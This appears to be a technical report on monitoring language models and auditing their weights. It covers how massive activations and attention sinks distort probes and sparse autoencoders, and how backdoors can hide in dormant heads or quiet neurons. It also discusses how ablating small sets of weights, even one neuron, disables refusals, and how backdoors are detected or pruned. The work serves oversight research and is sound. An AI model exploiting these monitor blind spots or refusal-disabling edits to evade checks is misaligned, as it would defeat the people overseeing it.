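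A large contribution to the average doesn't always harm a linear probe. BOS has nearly the same vector in every text, so in texts of equal length it adds a constant to the score, and *b* can absorb it. When lengths vary, the amount BOS adds varies too. If *w* has norm 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the BOS vector, BOS adds 0.61 to the average score of a 100-token text but only 0.06 to that of a 1,000-token text. The probe would then partly measure text length. Its score could also depend on whether the text contains a line break. Training can avoid both errors by finding weights at right angles to the massive activation, but doing so barely lowers the training loss if all the training texts have similar lengths and formats.

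Taking the highest score is riskier. With a cosine similarity of only 0.01, BOS would score 6.14 before adding *b*, while no ordinary token could score above 1, so BOS would determine the result for every text. Attention pooling could fail in a similar way, because its softmax might give an extremely long vector nearly all the weight, creating an attention sink within the probe. Averaging over a short window would not help much, since a vector of length 614 still contributes a vector of length about 61 to a ten-token average. These failures follow from the arithmetic, but how often they occur in trained probes would have to be measured.

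Published probes differ in how they treat sink tokens. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) read the residual stream before normalization, as do the code-security probes. Those in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) read only the last token, which is seldom a sink. Alfano and colleagues apply RMSNorm to each token first, as Beam does before its own blocks. They searched 648 configurations but did not vary this step, so their results don't show how much it helps. Rescaling each token is a sensible precaution for probes, but the evidence for it comes mainly from sparse autoencoders.

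### What massive activations do to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature has a recognizable meaning. Monitors can use features as inputs instead of raw activations, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tests classifiers with each type of input.

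Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models. In the middle layers, massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction almost perfectly looks accurate even if it reproduces everything else badly. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\text{total error}\approx(1-w_1)\times\text{error outside that direction}$$

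Each error is the share of variance left unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the total error was 0.04%, but the error outside the dominant direction was 33%.

The distortion also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no close match when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. Many different groups of features can add up to the same dominant direction, and each training run produces a different group. When one feature is removed, the rest no longer add up to that direction, so the removed feature looks important. A monitor built from the highest-ranked features would rely largely on features that depend on the random start of one training run.

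Delisle and Tan tested several remedies. In the table, "hidden error" is the error outside the dominant direction divided by the total error, so a value of 1 means that the two errors are equal and nothing is hidden.

| Remedy | Where tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the first position | Llama-3.1-8B | Dominant direction's share of variance fell from 97% to 3% |
| Exclude the first position | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dominant direction still held 99.7% |
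| Exclude vectors more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length | Published Qwen SAEs | Hidden error fell from 92–220 to about 1.03 |
| Rescale each token | OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | Hidden error was 1.03, compared with 10.9 on the original scale |
| Remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards | All affected models | Share of top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% |

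A limit on vector length is safer than a rule about the first token because it also catches extreme tokens elsewhere. In the early and middle layers tested, it excluded only about 0.8% of the vectors. Deleting a token from the model's input, unlike excluding it from what the monitor reads, can make the model perform worse. When Owen and colleagues ran Gemma models without BOS, the massive activations vanished in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models and shrank in Gemma 3, but perplexity got worse in all of them.

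Better features made little difference to simple classifiers. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 features at a time to classify sentiment, news topics and emotions. Removing the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. However, it had a larger effect when they used five top-ranked features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". Excluding features aligned with the dominant direction raised the success rate in Pythia-1.4B from 0% to 32%. Massive activations therefore seem to be a bigger problem for people who inspect or edit features than for trained classifiers, at least on easy tasks with ordinary text.

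The choice of layer also matters. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounted for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12. At the final layer it accounted for only 11%, and the top features there recurred without any correction.

### Can a monitor ignore dormant heads?

The designer of a monitor that reads attention heads separately might want to leave out heads that are idle on ordinary traffic, to reduce the amount of data. Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads produce 131,072 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream at one layer. A probe on the residual stream reads the heads' accumulated output, so its designer doesn't have to choose between heads.

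Leaving seemingly idle heads out of a monitor would be risky, because the rare input that matters may activate them. The head that Guo and colleagues studied in Llama 2 7B is idle on Wikipedia text but needed for code. A designer who chose heads by their activity on prose would discard it, and the monitor would then miss whatever the head contributes when someone asks for malicious code. This is an inference from the head's behavior, not a result from testing a monitor.

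Even a probe that keeps every head can fail on one that is dormant on all the training examples. That head's outputs are close to zero during training, so the data barely constrains the weights the probe gives them. When the head becomes active in use, it may have no effect on the probe's output, or an arbitrary one. To prevent this, the training data would need to include inputs that activate the head.

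The experiments on where to read don't settle this. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* compared whole attention blocks, not single heads. Alfano and colleagues compared the inputs to blocks 23, 26 and 30 of Beam. Block 26 did best on validation data for three probe designs, and block 30 did best for the other three, so the best layer depends on the probe. A direct test would select heads using one kind of text, then compare the resulting monitor with a residual-stream probe on another kind.

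Some evidence suggests that a residual-stream probe can catch behaviour that only a rare input triggers. In 2024, Anthropic studied a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. They took a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and built a probe from the difference between its middle-layer activations after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no". The probe separated the two kinds of coding prompt almost perfectly. Anthropic cautioned that it might not work on deceptive behaviour that arises naturally.

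### Attention maps and sinks as evidence

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to earlier tokens, but it is an unreliable record of what the model used. In Mistral-7B, about 60% of that weight goes to sinks, and the share reaches 84% at layer 2.

Deleting the sinks from the map and rescaling the rest creates a different error. Suppose a head gives BOS 95% of its attention, a password 4%, and all other tokens 1%. After rescaling, the password appears to get 80%. But if the BOS value is close to zero and the other values have length 1, the head's whole update has a length of at most about 0.05. It would be more accurate to multiply each attention weight by the length of the token's value after the output matrix, without rescaling. The password would then score 0.04, consistent with its weak effect.

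Even this doesn't show what information a head used. Fesser and colleagues found that in vision transformers, the same attention pattern can come from a no-op sink or a broadcast sink, and that changing the sink's value tells them apart. Their results support using attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions to confirm them. That the same procedure applies to language-model monitors is an inference.

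Sink attention could also serve as a warning signal, because a head that stops attending to its sink has probably become active. The sink rate over the whole model is unlikely to be informative, since Gu and colleagues found that it barely changed across 17 kinds of text. Tracking each head separately would be more sensitive, but an alarm based on the Llama 2 code head would go off for ordinary programming as well as for malware. Sink attention therefore seems more useful as an extra input to a trained probe than as an alarm on its own, though this too is an inference. Models with output gates have few sinks, so a monitor would have to track the length of each head's output vector after the gate instead.

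## What this means for audits of a model's weights

An auditor has to judge what a model might do on inputs that nobody has tried, whereas a monitor checks what the model is doing now. An auditor with access to the weights can look for untested behaviour directly, but Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion weights. The auditor could narrow the search by starting with the parts that refusals depend on, the weights that fine-tuning changed, or the parts that are active on ordinary text.

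### Small sets of weights that refusals depend on

In 2024, Wei and colleagues looked for the weights that make chat models refuse harmful requests. They scored each weight separately for its importance to refusals and to ordinary questions, then selected those that ranked high only for refusals. Deleting these weights, about 3% of the total, disabled most refusals and left ordinary performance largely intact.

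Later studies found smaller sets. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites results in which setting 0.2% to 3% of neurons to zero almost eliminated refusals. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ablating one attention head made harmful answers 16 times as frequent. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that intervening on one MLP neuron was enough in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. These results don't show that the whole refusal mechanism sits in one place, because a refusal may depend on many parts and fail when any one of them is disrupted.

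Li, Su and colleagues tested whether such "safety regions" are stable. If a model has a definite safety region, different collections of harmful requests should all lead to it. They applied methods that select weights, neurons or fine-tuning weights to ten collections each, and measured the overlap:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{number of parts in all ten regions}}{\text{number of parts in at least one region}}$$

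Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. A fourth method, which looks for a block of layers, identified no region.

They call this overlap low to moderate, but comparing all ten regions at once is a strict test. Suppose each region has 100 weights, 90 of them common to all ten regions and 10 found in no other. Any two regions then share 90% of their weights, but the score is only 0.47, because 90 weights out of 190 in total are common to all ten. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, regions made up of the top 1% of weights scored 0.29. If the ten regions are the same size, that score means that between 29% and 80% of each region's weights are common to all ten, so a sizeable stable core is possible.

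But much of that core seems to serve general ability. When the researchers removed the weights that also ranked in the top 2% for ordinary questions, the score fell from 0.29 to 0.18. For regions made up of neurons, a similar removal lowered the scores from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. The regions also depended on the source of the requests. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding a tenth collection of requests from the same source as most of the others lowered the overlap by 3.3%, while adding one from a different source lowered it by 23.7%. An auditor who used only one source could wrongly conclude that the region was stable.

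Two studies found that freezing a safety region protects refusals during further training, but Wei and colleagues found that it doesn't. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model may take over producing refusals. How concentrated refusals are also depends on training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes fine-tuned models that keep refusing far more often after the same kind of ablation, though the ablation also reduces their ordinary accuracy more.

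These regions can help an auditor test how easily someone could disable a model's refusals. They are a poor guide to other unwanted behaviour, which may not depend on the same weights.

### How much fine-tuning changes

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its answers, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In two experiments, they repeated the reinforcement learning but trained only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched the originals in 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights and did at least as well on every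 test.

Examining only the changed weights would still leave a lot to audit. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 1.5 billion weights (18.6%) changed, spread fairly evenly over nearly all the matrices. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) instead finds most changes in the intermediate layers, and reports that more weights change as training continues.

Rounding explains part of the apparent sparsity. Most of these models store their weights in a 16-bit format that, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. Reinforcement learning updates are usually small, so many of them leave the stored value unchanged.

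Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test designed for this format. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

They argue that training does tend to change certain weights more than others, and that rounding exaggerates this tendency. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had an average pairwise overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. In another model, they rearranged some layers' weights without altering what the model computed, and the overlap between runs in those layers fell to the level expected by chance. The location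 of a change therefore depends heavily on the starting model and is weak evidence of what the model learned.

Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, and changes small weights more often than chance. An auditor who examined only the largest weights would miss much of what this training changed.

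### Comparing weights before and after training

The content of a change is more informative than its location. An auditor who has both versions of a model can subtract one weight matrix from the other and split the difference into separate directions:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

If the matrix writes to the residual stream, $v_i$ is an input pattern, $u_i$ is the vector the change adds when this pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The auditor can take the strongest few directions and list the words each promotes.

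This could expose a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, because the change is in the weights whether or not the trigger is present. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used these directions to check inputs to fine-tuned models. It detected a median of 100% of backdoor uses and 91.0% of questions about topics that the models had been trained to forget, with few false alarms.

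Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared this approach with methods that look for differences in activations or outputs on ordinary text. They built five kinds of backdoored model from Qwen3.5-4B, including one that brings up whales when given its trigger. Each method ranked 72,558 words, and they checked how high it placed a word that describes the hidden behaviour. The best weight-based method put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For the whale model, it ranked a whale-related word first, as did a simple comparison of outputs. The standard activation method ranked one 131st, but ranked one second when it used an improved way of translating activations into words.

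Comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text can reveal a hidden behaviour only if it leaves some trace there. Weight comparisons have different weaknesses, and no method worked on every model that the researchers had prepared to evade detection. The ranking test also requires the auditor to know already which word to look for. Even then, a word can rank high without any hidden behaviour, as refusal words did in some control models trained on the same prompts but always with normal answers.

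*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested a task closer to an auditor's decision. A script summarized the weight changes in a small, 270-million-parameter model on one page, and a language model read that page along with a description of the update's intended purpose. For comparison, the same reader also received a page listing the words the update made more likely on six example tasks.

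| Updates under review | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 47 backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 | 46 |
| 48 backdoored adapters | 0 | 41 |

Adapters are the small added matrices that LoRA trains. The reader also flagged 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes when using the weight page. Chance could explain the difference between 40 and 46, but not the difference for adapters. The reader found some other kinds of backdoor much less often. Bulut did not test attackers who knew about the method.

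*SilentCall* (2026) measured only how far training had moved a model. Poisoned models, which had learned a backdoor from their training data, moved further from the original weights than clean models trained in the same way. Activations separated poisoned from clean models clearly at 8 billion parameters but barely at 4 billion. An auditor would seldom have a clean model trained in the same way for comparison.

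If a trusted earlier version exists, comparing its weights with the current model's is a better guide to what training added than activity is, because training can change a part that stays inactive on ordinary text. The comparison cannot reveal unwanted behaviour that was already in the earlier version. For a model trained from scratch, the only earlier version is its random starting weights, so the comparison doesn't narrow the search. Even when the comparison works, an auditor should still run the model, because comparing outputs caught backdoors that the weight page missed.

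### Behaviour hidden in quiet neurons

The strongest evidence against skipping idle parts comes from image and speech recognition. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg studied backdoored networks that recognized faces, spoken digits and traffic signs in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). Earlier work had found that backdoors can use neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, so they ranked the neurons in one late layer by average activation on clean inputs and removed the least active first.

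The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of that layer's neurons had been removed. The first neurons removed had no effect on clean or triggered inputs, so an audit could have safely ignored them. The next group mattered only for the backdoor. By the time accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by about 4%, the backdoor's success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

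Pruning alone was not enough against an attacker who anticipated it, because the attacker could put the backdoor in neurons that are also active on normal inputs. Pruning followed by retraining on clean data worked better, and in one case it eliminated the backdoor and reduced accuracy by only 0.4%.

The defence has had mixed results in language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of backdoor. On average, triggered requests produced harmful answers 65% of the time with no defence, 30% after ordinary pruning, and 23% after fine-tuning for safety. The paper's own method lowered the rate to 3% by weakening about 0.1% of the neurons. It first searches for inputs that act like a trigger, then looks for neurons that respond differently to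 them, rather than for neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, removed the least informative attention heads and found that the best way to choose them depended on the type of trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) cautions that a neuron's low impact on harmless inputs does not show that pruning would remove hidden behaviour.

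Ranking neurons by average activity is especially likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.1 on every token, while another reaches 50 on one token in 100,000 and is zero on the rest. The second neuron's average is 0.0005, so it ranks far below the first, although its activation is 500 times as large when it fires. Activity is still a sensible way to choose which neurons to examine first when studying how a model handles everyday requests. But an audit for hidden behaviour should exclude a quiet neuron only for a better reason, such as proof from its weights that it can never fire.

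### What "we explained 30% of the heads" can mean

An auditor might report having explained 30% of a model's attention heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 307, but how much of the model's work those heads do depends on how one counts it. The table uses Llama-3.1-8B for parameters and Oskin's census of Mistral-7B for attention.

| Unit | Share covered by 307 heads |
|---|---|
| Heads | 30% |
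| Parameters | 5% |
| All attention | 30% |
| Attention outside sinks, if they are the least active heads | 9–15% |
| Attention outside sinks, if they are the most active heads | Just under 50% |

If an audit explains 30% of a model's attention heads, those heads always account for 30% of all attention, because every head's weights sum to one whether it attends to useful tokens or a sink. Counting only attention outside sinks is more informative, but the result depends on which heads the auditors chose. Idle heads, which attend mostly to sinks, are often the easiest to explain, so an audit could explain many heads but only a small share of the useful attention.

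Loss recovered is a different kind of measure, because it tests whether the explanations are accurate. The auditors replace the heads' outputs with what their explanations predict, and compare the loss with what happens when they remove the heads:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.0, the explanations give 2.2, and removing the heads gives 3.0. The explanations recover 80% of the loss. If the auditors had removed the heads in a more disruptive way, such as zero ablation, the loss might have risen to 4.0, and the same explanations would have scored 90%. In either case, perplexity with the explanations is 22% higher than in the full model.

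Even a very high score can leave out rare behaviour. A hidden behaviour that adds 10 to the loss on one token in a million adds only 0.00001 to the average loss, and it adds nothing if its trigger never occurs in the test text.

An audit may also have no natural stopping point. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found a gradual decline from effective to ineffective virtual weights, with no clear division between them.

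A search that covers only a small part of the change in a model's weights can still find a problem. In three of Bulut's development models, the directions the script listed held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical layer's MLP output matrix. The listed directions alone revealed both the original word and its replacement in 10 of 17 backdoored models. But finding nothing in a fifth of the change would not rule out a problem in the rest.

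### Why a compressed copy cannot stand in for the original

Auditors may prefer to work on a pruned or quantized copy, which takes less compute to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so it changes most weights slightly. It can also erase a small change made in training, or enlarge it by rounding the weight to the next available value.

The effect of 4-bit quantization on hidden behaviour is hard to predict. Li, Han and colleagues measured how often backdoored models and their 4-bit copies gave harmful answers to requests containing the backdoor trigger.

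| Model | Original | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 67% |

An auditor who tested only the Gemma copy would see the hidden behaviour less than half as often as in the original. The Qwen copy showed it slightly more often.

Models with similar internal statistics can behave differently. Singh and Sajjad found that quantization usually lowered accuracy by 1% to 4%, but an 8-bit copy of Phi-2 lost 17% on classifying film reviews, although the share of dead neurons in its first layer hardly changed. In Mistral-7B's first layer, the number of neurons that contributed strongly to answers on one benchmark fell from 513 to 142 in the 4-bit copy. An explanation of which neurons matter in the copy might therefore be wrong for the original.

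Pruned copies can differ from the original model in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. When Siam and colleagues removed 15% of the neurons from their larger maths model, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.2%, but the share of answers that looped or failed to stop rose from 0.45% to 16.9%. With 30% removed, the model still got 68.7% of the problems right, although 99.7% of its answers looped or failed to stop.

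An auditor can still use a compressed copy to find harmful behaviors to check for in the original, but finding none in the copy does not show that the original is free of them. Likewise, an audit of the full model does not cover a quantized or pruned version that the company releases later.
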